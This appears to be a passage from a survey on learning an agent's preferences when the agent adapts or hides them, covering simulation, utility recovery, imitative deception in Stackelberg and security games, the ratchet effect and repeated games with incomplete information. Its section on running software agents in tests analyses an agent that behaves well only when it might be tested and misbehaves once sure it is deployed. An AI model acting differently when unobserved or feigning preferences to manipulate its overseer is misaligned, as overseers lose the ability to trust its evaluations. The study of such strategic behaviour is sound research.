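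Another reply is that the agent may not notice the change. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that forward-looking people would eventually spot a systematic change in policy, but it cites work by Leeper, Sims and Zha arguing that the public may take a long time to learn of a modest one. Until then, people's old responses remain a good guide to their behaviour. This is a fair defence of a central bank that moves interest rates slightly more than usual. It is little help to a learner that announces its new rule, as most of the theory in this field requires, because the agent then knows at once that its old responses are no longer the best ones.

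### Simulating the agent

A simulated agent lets the learner make mistakes without affecting the real one. For example, a seller could try a hundred pricing rules on a simulated buyer before using one with a real customer. The usefulness of the results depends on how closely the simulated buyer's response to a rule it has not encountered before matches a real customer's.

Economists use agent-based models to simulate an economy as many interacting individuals, and they usually write the individuals' rules of behaviour by hand and leave them fixed. *ADAGE* (2025) points out that Lucas's objection then applies to the simulation as much as to a fitted formula. It proposes a model with two layers. In one, the simulated individuals learn how to respond as their circumstances change, and in the other, the designer's policy adjusts to what they do. The paper claims only that this helps to mitigate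 the problem. The simulated individuals still adapt in the way the programmer chose, which may not be how real people adapt.

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on people in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*. In their phone game, a computer-controlled travel agent sees seven reviews of a hotel and shows the player one. The player scores a point for going to a good hotel or avoiding a bad one. Over ten rounds, a player can learn that one travel agent always shows the best review and that another is honest. They collected 87,204 decisions from 245 players, of whom 210 met one set of six travel agents and 35 met a different set. The task was to predict the second group's decisions from the first group's. The travel agents play the learner's part because they move first and the players respond, so the task amounts to forecasting responses to a new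 policy.

Shapira and colleagues added decisions by simulated players to the predictor's training data. These players faced travel-agent strategies drawn at random from 1,179 possibilities. A simulated player sometimes trusts the travel agent based on its record, sometimes judges the hotel from the text of the review, and sometimes chooses at random. The simulation represents learning by making the player more likely to choose correctly as the rounds go by, without specifying how it improves. The extra data raised overall accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6%, and raised accuracy on the hardest cases for the predictor, roughly 15% of the total, from 53.7% to 60.8%.

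The gain is real but modest, and the predictor was still wrong in about 40% of the hard cases. Simulated data could not replace the human data, since a predictor trained on simulated players alone reached only 78.6% accuracy. The extra data also made no difference to accuracy when the researchers stopped the simulated players from improving with experience. But the simulated players do not plan ahead, and the travel agents were not trying to find out what anyone wanted. The experiment therefore supports simulating agents that learn, but does not show whether a simulation can capture agents that hide their preferences.

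A learner can also build the simulation while dealing with the agent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that negotiate with each other repeatedly, for instance over the price of an item when each side's limit is private. Before each turn, the learner takes these steps.

1. It gives a second language model the record of past negotiations and asks it to summarise the other side's habits and play its part.
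2. It thinks of several different strategies and drafts a message for each.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation for each draft against the imitation.
4. It sends the draft that led to the best simulated result.

With this help, the learner improved as the negotiations went on and did better than with the other methods Liu and colleagues tried. Models that had the record of earlier negotiations but not this help mostly did no better at the end of 20 negotiations than at the start.

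The imitation treats the agent's average past behaviour as fixed and copies it. Liu and colleagues defend this with a theorem about fictitious play, the classical procedure behind their method. In simple games, a slightly randomised version of fictitious play has regret of order √T against any opponent, even one that keeps changing. But this is ordinary regret, which does not count what a seller loses when a buyer refuses good prices to get lower ones. If a buyer turns down 0.5 because the old rule rewarded her for it, the imitation will turn down 0.5 too. Lucas's objection applies in full to this kind of simulation because it is still a predictor, even if it can hold a conversation.

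### Running the agent itself in a test

When the agent is software, the learner may not need to simulate it, because the learner can run the agent itself in a test. The learner then doesn't have to guess how far ahead the agent plans. However, the test is informative only if the agent can't tell it from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard example of this problem. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while the tests lasted.

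*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) treats such tests as a decision problem for the agent. An agent with imperfect recall forgets things it once knew, in this case whether anyone has tested it before. It then can't tell a test from real use, and the best it can do is choose one probability of behaving well and apply it every time. In one of the paper's examples, the agent receives 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well in real use. It receives nothing if it misbehaves in a test, because the learner then never puts it to use.

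Suppose the learner always runs exactly n tests. If the agent behaves well with probability p, it expects to earn

pⁿ × (10 − 9p),

since it must pass all n tests and then gets 1 with probability p and 10 otherwise. The best p is 10n / (9(n + 1)), up to a maximum of 1. The last column of the table supposes that half of all agents have these preferences, and that the other half prefer to behave well and always do.

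| Number of tests | Chance that the agent behaves well each time | Chance that it passes every test | Probability that an agent that passed prefers to misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 36% |
| 2 | 74% | 55% | 35% |
| 5 | 93% | 68% | 40% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Tewolde and colleagues describe two benefits of testing. It screens out agents that misbehave, and it gives the rest a reason to behave, since they might be in a test. The table shows that this deterrence can make screening less informative. This agent would misbehave every time if there were no tests, but with nine it never does, even though it values misbehaving ten times as much. A perfect record is then no evidence of which kind of agent the learner has. Beyond two tests, each further test makes a pass weaker evidence about preferences.

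This may be enough for a learner that only wants good behaviour, as long as the agent keeps believing that any moment could be a test. But the learner has suppressed the behaviour that would have revealed the agent's utility function. It has measured how the agent acts when it might be in a test, which poorly predicts how the agent will act once it is sure the tests are over. The method can hardly be used with people, because the learner can't make them forget.

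### Recovering the utility function

In the third approach, the learner tries to recover the agent's utility function, as the part of the agent that stays the same when the policy changes. It assumes a model of how the agent's utility determines its responses, such as best response or Boltzmann choice, and looks for the utility function that makes the observed responses most likely. To predict behaviour under a new policy, it applies the same model to the recovered utility function and the new policy.

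Waugh and colleagues forecast drivers' routes by assuming that each driver's utility is a weighted sum of travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped, with unknown weights. Their method looks for a forecast in which, whatever the weights are, drivers would have no more to gain by switching routes than they had in the observed data. Many forecasts meet this condition, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond it. The same calculation also gives an estimate of the weights.

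They then added a new highway to the game. Counting can't predict how many drivers will take it, because it doesn't appear in the records. The utility-based method scored 3.1, and a standard statistical model given the same features scored 4.2. A perfect forecast would score about 2.7 and a blind guess about 6.8. The drivers were simulated and followed an equilibrium that Waugh and colleagues had computed, so the assumption that drivers have little to gain by switching was true by construction. The drivers also responded only to each other and did not try to influence a planner, for example by taking a slow road in the hope that the planner would widen it.

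A learner that assumes a myopic agent can rule out the agent's true preferences if the agent is not myopic. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh, 2025) studies a learner that offers the agent a share of the learner's payoff and infers from the reply how the agent weighs one good against another. The paper assumes that the agent is myopic and never makes mistakes, so each reply permanently rules out some weights. Suppose the agent puts weight w on bananas and 1 − w on apples, and the learner offers it three apples for two bananas. An honest agent accepts if w is at most 0.6. An agent with w = 0.5 that is holding out for a fourth apple refuses, and the learner discards every weight up to 0.6, including the true one. Later honest replies cannot restore the true weight, and they can rule out all the remaining weights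 too.

With a better model of how the agent plans, the learner can draw conclusions that counting responses would not support. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an agent that goes to a doughnut shop more often than to a vegetarian café. Once, it takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. Most of the 50 people who saw these episodes concluded that the agent was avoiding temptation and preferred the café, even though it went there less often. A computer model that allowed for such planning gave the same result.

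### Telling preferences from beliefs and mistakes

What an agent does also depends on what it expects others to do. Someone who makes a generous offer in a negotiation may be kind, or may think that the other side would reject anything less. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, built a model that keeps the two apart. A proposer offers to trade coloured chips that both players need to cross a board. In the model, the appeal of an offer to the proposer is

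(w₁ × own gain + w₂ × other player's gain) × believed chance of acceptance,

and the proposer chooses more appealing offers more often. The weights w₁ and w₂ are preferences. The believed chance of acceptance has weights of its own, which describe what the proposer thinks the other player cares about.

Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two settings of these weights produce the same behaviour across all possible offers. Their argument starts with offers so good for the other player that the proposer feels sure of acceptance. The last factor is then close to 1, so only the proposer's own preferences affect the choice. As the offers become less attractive to the other player, how the proposer's interest falls reveals its beliefs about whether they will be accepted.

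Several versions of the model were fitted to 536 offers by 69 people. The score measures how surprising the real offers were under each version, so a lower score is better.

| What the model assumes about the proposer's beliefs | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (offers chosen at random) | 5.01 |
| The other player has the same preferences as the proposer | 4.50 |
| No beliefs (the proposer looks only at the offer) | 4.42 |
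| Correct beliefs about the other player | 4.09 |
| Whatever beliefs fit best | 4.07 |

The gap between the last two rows is weak evidence that people's beliefs were slightly off (p = 0.07). The middle of the table matters more for a learner, because giving the proposer the wrong beliefs produced a worse fit than giving the proposer none. Adding beliefs to a model therefore helps only if they are roughly right.

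The participants did an unrelated task between rounds and met a random partner each time, so they had no reason to influence anyone's later behaviour. A forward-looking buyer has a different kind of belief, about how the seller will use her response. The same idea for separating beliefs from preferences would apply to her, but it would be expensive, because the seller would need a first offer so good that she takes it despite its effect on later prices. Under the rule in the original example, with γ = 0.9, the seller would have to pay the buyer with value 0.8 about 1.54 to take the good, and a buyer with value 0.4 about 0.19. These thresholds distinguish the two buyers, but a proof that covers all possible offers can depend on offers that no seller would make.

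Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply the utility approach to AI systems. Three language models played short games with a partner, in which they could pay into a common fund, help to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a resource that might run out. The preferences to recover were the weights that a model puts on its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them and the environment. If a language model contributes little, it may care little about its partner, but it may also be failing to think beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimate preferences and decision errors together. The probability of an action a is

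P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × p_full(a) + ω × p_one(a)] + ε / (number of actions).

Here p_full is the Boltzmann choice probability for an agent that plans to the end of the game, with a discount factor that the learner also estimates, and p_one is the same for an agent that looks only one step ahead. ω is how often the agent is short-sighted, and ε is how often it picks at random. Both p_full and p_one also allow for a habit of repeating the last action. The learner assigns a probability to every combination of preferences and errors according to how well that combination explains the agent's choices, so the learner doesn't have to settle on one explanation for a low contribution.

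This worked better than assuming perfect planning. A model fitted to one game also predicted the language model's choices in another. Its predictions were generally at least as accurate as those of a benchmark that used the priorities the researchers had given the language model and assumed it pursued them perfectly. A learner needs this kind of transfer when it changes its policy.

But the preferences themselves did not always carry over. On standard questionnaires, with no instructions about what to value, all three language models gave about as much weight to a partner's payoff as to their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. The difference persisted in final rounds, with nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness alone can't explain it. Although nobody was trying to hide anything, a utility function recovered from the questionnaires would have misled a learner about the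 games. Utility recovery depends on something about the agent staying the same across settings, which was true here between games but not between questionnaires and games.

The language models also knew exactly what their partners would do, because the partners followed scripts that the researchers disclosed. Abels and colleagues have not tested partners that adapt. They warn that with such partners, a learner would need to model the agent's expectations, or it could mistake the agent's wrong expectations for preferences. They add that estimating preferences and errors together does not guarantee a unique way to divide behaviour between the two.

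### The buyer at a committed price

The three approaches can make very different forecasts about the buyer who values a good at 0.8. Under the seller's old rule, she refused a price of 0.5 and then bought ten times at 0.3, but she will buy at 0.5 if the seller commits to that price for every round. The table gives each kind of learner's forecast from the old records, assuming that she never makes mistakes and that all values lie between 0 and 1.

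| Learner's model | What it takes from the old records | Forecast at a committed 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | She refuses 0.5 | Refuses |
| Simulation that imitates her past behaviour | She refuses 0.5 | Refuses |
| Simulation that plans ahead, with a value of 0.8 | Nothing, since the seller supplied the value | Accepts |
| Utility recovery, assuming a myopic buyer | Her value is between 0.3 and 0.5 | Refuses |
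| Utility recovery, assuming γ = 0.9 | Her value is at least 0.3 | Accepts if her value is 0.5 or more |

The myopic version of utility recovery gives a more precise answer than the models that include anticipation, but it is wrong. Only the models that include anticipation allow for the right answer, though they cannot identify it from the data. A buyer with γ = 0.9 would have refused the first offer at any value up to 1, so the seller learns nothing about her value from the refusal, and learns only that it is at least 0.3 from her later purchases. If the seller initially considered all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, it should now give a 71% chance that she accepts.

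That 71% is still useful because it gives the seller a reason to try the new price. Once the seller commits to a price of 0.5, the buyer has nothing to gain by pretending, so her response in a single round shows whether her value is above 0.5. A seller that trusts the predictor expects no sales at 0.5, so it never offers that price and never sees the response that would show the prediction was wrong.

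Suppose instead that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 5, so that she sometimes refuses a price below her value. Her responses in the ten later rounds no longer affect the price, which is 0.3. Ten purchases in those rounds are about 52 times as likely if her value is 0.8 as if it is 0.4. A learner that wrongly assumes she is myopic will count her first refusal as evidence for 0.4 over 0.8, by about 3.4 to 1, but the ten purchases outweigh it. The learner reaches the right value even though it misunderstands her planning, because most of its data come from rounds in which she had no reason to mislead it.

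Every forecast of acceptance also assumes that she believes the seller. Suppose she suspects that the old rule is still in force. With γ = 0.9, she gives up 0.3 by refusing and gains about 2.3 if her suspicion is right, so she keeps refusing until she is at least 87% sure that the rule has changed. Until then, the predictor fitted to her old refusals will be right, while a planning model that assumes she believes the announcement will wrongly predict acceptance.

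## How does an agent gain by acting as if it had other preferences?

The buyer with value 0.8 misled the seller by responding as a buyer with value 0.4 would. An agent can do the same in any game by picking a false utility function and giving the best response for that function to every move the learner tries. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls this imitative deception. The responses fit the false utility function perfectly, so more data of the same kind will only make the learner more confident in it.

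### A two-by-two game

In this game, the learner chooses Up or Down and the agent chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the learner's payoff first and the agent's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The learner plays Up with probability p, and the agent sees p before it responds. The learner always earns 1 more by playing Up and 2 more if the agent plays Right, so it wants the highest p at which the agent still plays Right. For the agent, Left is worth p and Right is worth 2(1 − p), so an honest agent plays Right as long as p is at most 2/3. The learner settles on 2/3 and earns 2.67, while the agent earns 0.67.

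Suppose the agent acts as if Down-Right were worth some smaller amount w. It then plays Right only when p is at most w/(1 + w), and the learner settles on that lower value. The agent's true utility is still 2(1 − p), so it gains as p falls.

| Value the agent pretends to put on Down-Right | Learner's p | Learner earns | Agent really earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
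| 0.25 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 1.9 |

The agent gains by acting as if it likes Right less than it does. The learner then thinks that the agent is barely willing to play Right, so it plays Down more often to keep the agent playing Right. This benefits the agent because Down-Right is its favourite outcome. Once the learner has settled at p = 0.2, the agent can stop lying, because Right is its true best response there.

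The agent loses by lying only while the learner is still testing. If the learner tries p = 1/2, Right is worth 1 to the agent and Left is worth 0.5. An agent imitating the 0.25 type has to play Left and give up 0.5, while the learner earns 0.5 instead of 2.5. If the learner already knows that Down-Right is worth either 2 or 0.25 to the agent, this one response convinces it that the value is 0.25, and the agent earns 0.93 more in every later round than it would have by being honest. Over a long relationship, the agent gains overall from lying for any γ above about 0.35.

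A learner that knows less has to run more tests, and the agent has to lie in more of them. Suppose the learner searches by repeated halving, starting at p = 1/2. The liar plays Left at 1/2 and again at 1/4, and earns only 0.75 in those two rounds, while an honest agent would have earned 1.75. The learner then tries 1/8, where the liar plays Right and earns 1.75. The liar has now caught up with the honest agent, before the search is over, because the search shifts towards the moves that the agent prefers. After ten rounds the liar has earned about 8.2 to the honest agent's 7.2.

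### The best false utility function

The learner can protect itself against this kind of lie by playing its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case, which guarantees it a minimum payoff however the agent responds. In the two-by-two game, always playing Up guarantees it 1. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that if the learner trusts what it learns, the agent can lead it to any combination of move and response that gives the learner at least its maximin payoff. In the two-by-two game this includes every outcome in which the agent plays Right, so the agent can push p as close to 0 as it likes and earn almost 2, the most the game can give it.

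Suppose the agent responds as it wants to at the move it is aiming for, and at every other move chooses the response that is worst for the learner. The learner then cannot earn more than its maximin payoff at any other move, so it settles on the one the agent wants. However, there may be no utility function that fits these responses, in which case a careful learner could notice the deception. The main step in the proof is to construct a false utility function that leads the learner to the same move. The agent can compute this function in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For each of its own responses, the agent finds the learner's move that gives the agent the most true utility while leaving the learner at least its maximin payoff, and then picks the best of these combinations.

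The learner might have several equally good moves under the false utility function and choose one the agent does not want. Birmpas and colleagues show that the agent can avoid this by accepting slightly less than the maximum payoff, unless the learner's own payoffs contain a particular kind of tie.

The learner can lose nearly everything it would have earned from an honest agent. In one example, the agent has a safe option worth 0.01 to it, and the learner earns 0.99 if the agent is honest. If the agent instead acts as if the safe option were worth 0.99, the learner's payoff falls to 0.01 and the agent's rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

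Security games are especially bad for the learner. In their study of a learning defender, Gan and colleagues consider one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If it fails, both sides get 0. When the attacker is honest, the defender learns to guard A three quarters of the time, so the attacker gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25. If the attacker instead acts as if A were worth only 1, the defender splits the guard's time equally between the targets. The attacker still attacks A, and now gains 1.5 on average while the defender loses 0.5.

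An equal split is the defender's maximin strategy, which it could have computed without knowing anything about the attacker. In security games, the attacker's best lie provably always has this result. The defender will never settle for less than its maximin payoff, so it will always put a certain minimum of protection on the target it expects the attacker to choose. The maximin strategy gives every target exactly that minimum, or no protection if the target needs none. The attacker always prefers less protection, so it can't do better than to face the maximin strategy and attack the target it really likes best. Often, the simplest way for the attacker to bring this about is to act as if it only wanted to harm the defender.

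### What the theory leaves out

These results leave out the agent's losses while the learner is learning, because Gan and colleagues expect that stage to be short compared with what follows. The results also assume that the agent knows the learner's payoffs, which it needs to predict how the learner will react. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) relaxes this assumption. A patient agent can explore how the learner reacts until it finds the best lie, and then keep to it.

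Another assumption is that the agent never drops the pretence. The agent loses nothing by keeping it up in the two-by-two game, but it can lose a lot in other games. The paper on imitative deception gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which can be put in terms of years in prison. Two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and two each if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets three. An honest agent always confesses, so the learner confesses too. But the agent could act as if it would rather serve one year alongside the learner than go free alone. A learner that has to choose one action outright will then stay silent, and each gets one year instead of two. The agent has to stay silent in every later round, even though confessing would set it free, because one confession would expose it.

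This lie also helps the learner, so deception does not always do harm. In randomly generated games, Gan and colleagues found that a learner that believed every lie usually earned almost as much as it would have earned from honest agents, though it lost more when there were more types to imitate. In the study of the learning defender, randomly generated lies also did little damage, but the defender's losses became large once the researchers made sure that the attacker could always imitate someone whose only aim was to harm the defender. How much a learner can lose therefore depends on whether it would believe the lies that serve the agent best.

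### Committing to a menu

The learner is easy to exploit because it always plays the best move against the utility function it has inferred. Instead, it can commit to a menu, which fixes in advance how it will treat each type the agent might imitate.

Suppose the defender announces that it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time if the attacker seems to value both targets at 1. An attacker with those values would attack B, so an attacker pretending to have them must attack B too. The pretender then gains 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest. If the attacker's values really are equal, the defender loses only 0.01 by making this change.

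The defender loses little by doing this because it hardly cares which of the two targets the attacker chooses. In the two-by-two game, however, the learner cares a lot whether the agent plays Left or Right. Suppose again that Down-Right is worth either 2 or 0.25 to the agent. The learner could announce that if the agent acts like the 0.25 type, it will set p just above 0.2, where that type plays Left. An agent whose true value is 2 would then earn about 0.2 by lying, which is less than it would earn by being honest. But a genuine 0.25 type also plays Left, and the learner earns about 0.2 from it instead of 2.2. Since the learner could earn 2.2 from both types by letting the impostors lie, the menu is worth using only if the chance that the true value is 2 is at least 81%.

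The learner can do better by randomising. If it sets p just below 0.2 about a third of the time and just above it otherwise, an impostor earns about 0.67, which is no more than it would earn by being honest. The learner now gets 0.87 from a genuine 0.25 type, and the menu is worth using if there is at least a 74% chance that the true value is 2. Gan and colleagues show that randomising also makes the best menu easier to find. If the learner requires that honesty be best for every type, it can compute the best randomised menu in polynomial time. Without randomisation, probably no fast method can guarantee much more than 1/n of what the learner would earn from the best menu, where n is the number of types.

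For security games, the study of the learning defender gives a fast method that does not need randomisation. It compares the defender's payoff with what the defender would get if the attacker were honest, and looks for the menu that makes this ratio as high as possible in the worst case. In simulations, the ratio was sometimes close to 1, even when the attacker could imitate someone who only wanted to do harm.

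All these methods require the learner to list every possible type in advance. When it can't, Gan and colleagues suggest a heuristic based on quantal response. If the attacker's apparent type would be indifferent between several targets, the defender randomly chooses which of them to make slightly more attractive, favouring those where an attack does less damage. In the example with one guard, the impostor would have to attack B half of the time and would get 1 on average. This is still more than the 0.75 it gets by acting honestly, so the heuristic reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. Birmpas and colleagues leave open how to design a good menu when the agent can imitate any utility function.

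### Misreporting to one's own software

People often let software act for them. An advertiser, for example, may tell a bidding program what a click is worth and leave it to compete with other advertisers' programs. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study whether users should tell such programs the truth. The "agent" in their title is the program, but the preferences that may be hidden are the user's. Even though each program is a no-regret learner, a user may gain from a false report, because the other programs learn from what the user's program does and the report can change their behaviour.

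In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus the total quantity produced. Each firm has a cost of 1/2 per unit, which it enters into the program that sets its output. The programs settle into the game's equilibrium for the costs the firms report.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
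| First reports 3/8, second 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

The first firm gains from its lie because its program produces more than the firm's true costs justify, and the other program learns to produce less. The quantities in the second row are the same as if the first firm had committed to its output before the second firm chose, so the lie gives it the advantage of moving first even though neither program moves first in any round. But the second firm can lie too. The last row shows the only pair of reports that neither firm would want to change alone, and both firms earn 28% less profit there than if they had told the truth.

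Kolumbus and Nisan found that lying can also end differently. In games like matching pennies, where one user wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, either user can usually gain by lying if the other is honest. If both lie as well as they can, they earn exactly what they would have earned by both being honest. In another example, one user has an action that is best whatever the other does. That user can gain by hiding this from their own program, and both users end up better off than if they had been honest.

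Second-price auctions are designed to encourage honesty. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so a person who bids directly can do no better than to bid their true value. But in a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan found that people who bid through a program gain by misreporting their values to it. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid and direct bidders should bid below their value, users do best by giving the program their true value.

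### The ratchet effect

To benefit from imitation, the agent may only need to do less than it could, like the regulated firm that avoids good years. It does not need to work out a false utility function. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies this effect in planned economies, where the planner revises a firm's incentives in response to the firm's output and cannot commit to how it will do so. Workers on piece rates, who are paid per item, face the same problem. Laffont and Tirole quote Katz and Kahn's observation that workers doubt management will keep paying a high rate to people who earn far more than the standard.

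A small example shows what is lost without commitment. An employer has one job to offer a worker in each of two years, and each job is worth 10 to the employer. The effort of doing it is equivalent to a loss of 4 for a skilled worker and 8 for an unskilled worker, and the employer thinks the two types are equally likely. Both sides value a payoff in the second year at 0.9 times the same payoff in the first, and a worker accepts an offer if accepting and refusing are equally good.

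| Employer's offer | What happens | Employer's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to 4 in both years | A skilled worker accepts twice, and an unskilled one never works | 5.7 |
| 7.6 in the first year, no commitment | Only a skilled worker accepts, and the second offer is 4 after acceptance and 8 after refusal | 4.8 |
| 8 in the first year, no commitment | Both types accept, so the employer learns nothing and offers 4 next | 4.7 |
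| 4 in the first year, no commitment | A skilled worker refuses at least half of the time | at most 4.2 |

Suppose the employer offers 4 in the first year without committing to anything for the second. If every skilled worker accepted, a refusal would prove that the worker was unskilled, and the employer would offer 8 in the second year. A skilled worker would gain 4 from that later offer, which is worth 3.6 a year earlier, so she would refuse the first offer too. To get her to reveal her skill, the employer has to pay her 3.6 above her cost in the first year. If it instead commits to not offering 8 after a refusal, it doesn't have to pay her anything above her cost. It has to keep that promise even when a refusal shows that the worker is unskilled and an offer of 8 would earn it 2. Being able to commit never leaves a learner worse off, since it can always commit to the rule it would have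 followed without commitment.

The 7.6 offer corresponds to a finding by Freixas and colleagues. In their model, the firm has either high or low productivity. The planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal which, but may have to offer a larger bonus for output than would be best if there were only one period.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a regulator that sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or effort. It proves that if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme leads every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. If a firm revealed its efficiency, the regulator would set second-period terms that left it no profit. A firm can look slightly less efficient than it is by working a little less. Because it was already choosing its best level of effort, this costs it very little now, but its gain next period is proportional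 to the size of the lie. For example, if a lie of size d costs d²/2 now and is worth 0.9d next period, a lie of 0.1 costs 0.005 and brings in 0.09.

The regulator could try to prevent this by paying more for low costs in the first period. But then a slightly less efficient firm would work harder to look more efficient, collect the extra payment, and quit before the second period. When types are close together, any payment large enough to stop firms from understating their efficiency also makes others overstate it. The employment example avoids this problem because the types are far enough apart that an unskilled worker who took the 7.6 would lose 0.4.

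The regulator therefore has to accept some pooling, in which different types act alike, so it can't tell them apart. Laffont and Tirole show that when the range of possible efficiencies is small, a lot of pooling is best. Gerardi and Maestri's *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* also finds pooling in relationships that can last indefinitely. If both sides are very patient and the employer initially thinks the worker is probably not very productive, the employer offers a contract that does not separate the types.

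If the regulator in Laffont and Tirole's model can commit to a plan for both periods, its best plan is to offer the same scheme in each and ignore what it learned in the first. To the firm, a plan whose terms differ between periods is equivalent to a lottery between two one-period schemes. In this model, replacing the lottery with its average makes both sides better off, so the regulator gains nothing by varying the terms.

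But many learners can't make such a promise. One government cannot bind the next, and private contracts rarely cover tasks or technologies that nobody has foreseen. The same problem can undermine the menus that discourage imitation. In the two-by-two game, the learner uses the menu to threaten that it will accept earning only 0.2 from an agent that acts like the 0.25 type. If the threat succeeds, only genuine 0.25 types will act that way, and the learner could then earn 2.2 by setting p to 0.2. An agent that expects the learner to do this will imitate the 0.25 type anyway.

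## How much can the learner lose to an agent that hides its preferences?

An agent that can imitate any type can reduce a trusting learner's payoff to the maximin value. A learner that expects deception can often do better. Its remaining loss depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict and on what limits the agent's manipulation.

### Pure conflict

In reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the case of complete conflict, in which the learner loses whatever the agent gains. The agent knows its own type, while the learner starts with only a probability for each type. In every round both sides move at the same time and then see each other's moves. The agent wants the highest average gain over a very long time.

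*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates the theory with small games, one of which is equivalent to the following. An attacker wants the contents of only one of two warehouses, East or West. Each night it breaks into one of them while the defender guards one. The attacker gains 1 if it enters the warehouse it wants while the defender is at the other, and nothing otherwise. The defender thinks the attacker is equally likely to want East or West.

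In a game that lasts one night, the attacker should go to the warehouse it wants, and it will succeed half of the time. If it does this in a long game, the defender knows its type after one night and guards that warehouse from then on, so the attacker expects to gain 0.5 in total. It does better to pick a warehouse at random every night, because it then succeeds on a quarter of nights and the defender never learns anything. If the attacker discounts future gains by a factor of γ per night, random choice is the better of these two plans for any γ above 0.5.

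In another of Renault's games, the agent should instead reveal its type. Suppose a lorry driver has a permit for either the north road or the south road, and an inspector patrols one of them each day. The driver pays a fine of 1 if caught on the other road, the one the permit doesn't cover. A driver who hid their type by choosing roads at random would pay on a quarter of days. A driver who always takes the permitted road reveals their type on the first day but never pays, so the inspector gains nothing from learning it.

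Aumann and Maschler's theorem applies to both the warehouse and road games. Let p be the learner's initial probability for the first type, and let u(p) be the most the agent can gain per round if it ignores its own type and both sides play the average of the two types' games. For the warehouses, u(p) = p(1−p), and for the roads, u(p) = −p(1−p). The theorem gives the agent's long-run average gain as cav u(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points.

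The concave function arises because the agent can make its first move depend on its type, which lets it shift the learner's probability from p to any set of new values that average to p. If the agent then ignores its type for the rest of the game, it earns u at the learner's new probability. In the warehouse example, the graph of u is a hill, so spreading out the learner's beliefs lowers the agent's average payoff, and the agent should reveal nothing. In the road example, the graph is a valley, so the agent does best to move the learner's probability to 0 or 1, where the learner is certain of the agent's type.

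A third game shows that the agent's best plan can lie between these extremes. With option 1, the learner loses 4 against the first type and nothing against the second, and option 2 does the reverse. With option 3, it loses 2 if the agent plays the action that matches its type and gains 2 if the agent plays the other action. If the learner knows the type, it loses nothing by picking whichever of the first two options suits that type, and if it knows nothing, it picks option 3 and breaks even on average. Suppose instead that the agent chooses one action at the start, with a 75% chance that it matches its type, and repeats it for ever. The learner is then 75% sure of the type. It loses 1 on average with option 3, and also with the better of the first two options, where it loses 4 a quarter of the time.

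| Game, with equal odds | Agent's gain if it reveals nothing | If it reveals everything | Under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Roads | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Three options | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In these games, a learner that knew the agent's type would lose nothing, so the last column also shows how much the learner loses by not knowing it. This loss recurs every round, so the learner's total loss grows in proportion to T in the first and third games.

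The agent can't do better than this because it can't use its knowledge without changing the learner's beliefs. Suppose the learner knew the agent's plan and, after every round, updated its probability that the agent is of a given type. If the two types start out equally likely, the expected squared changes in that probability add up to at most 1/4, however long the game lasts, so the probability must eventually settle. Once it has, the two types behave almost identically and the agent gains no more than u. Renault's version of the proof bounds what the agent can gain before then. Over 10,000 nights, the attacker can gain at most 100 on top of the 2,500 it gets by choosing at random.

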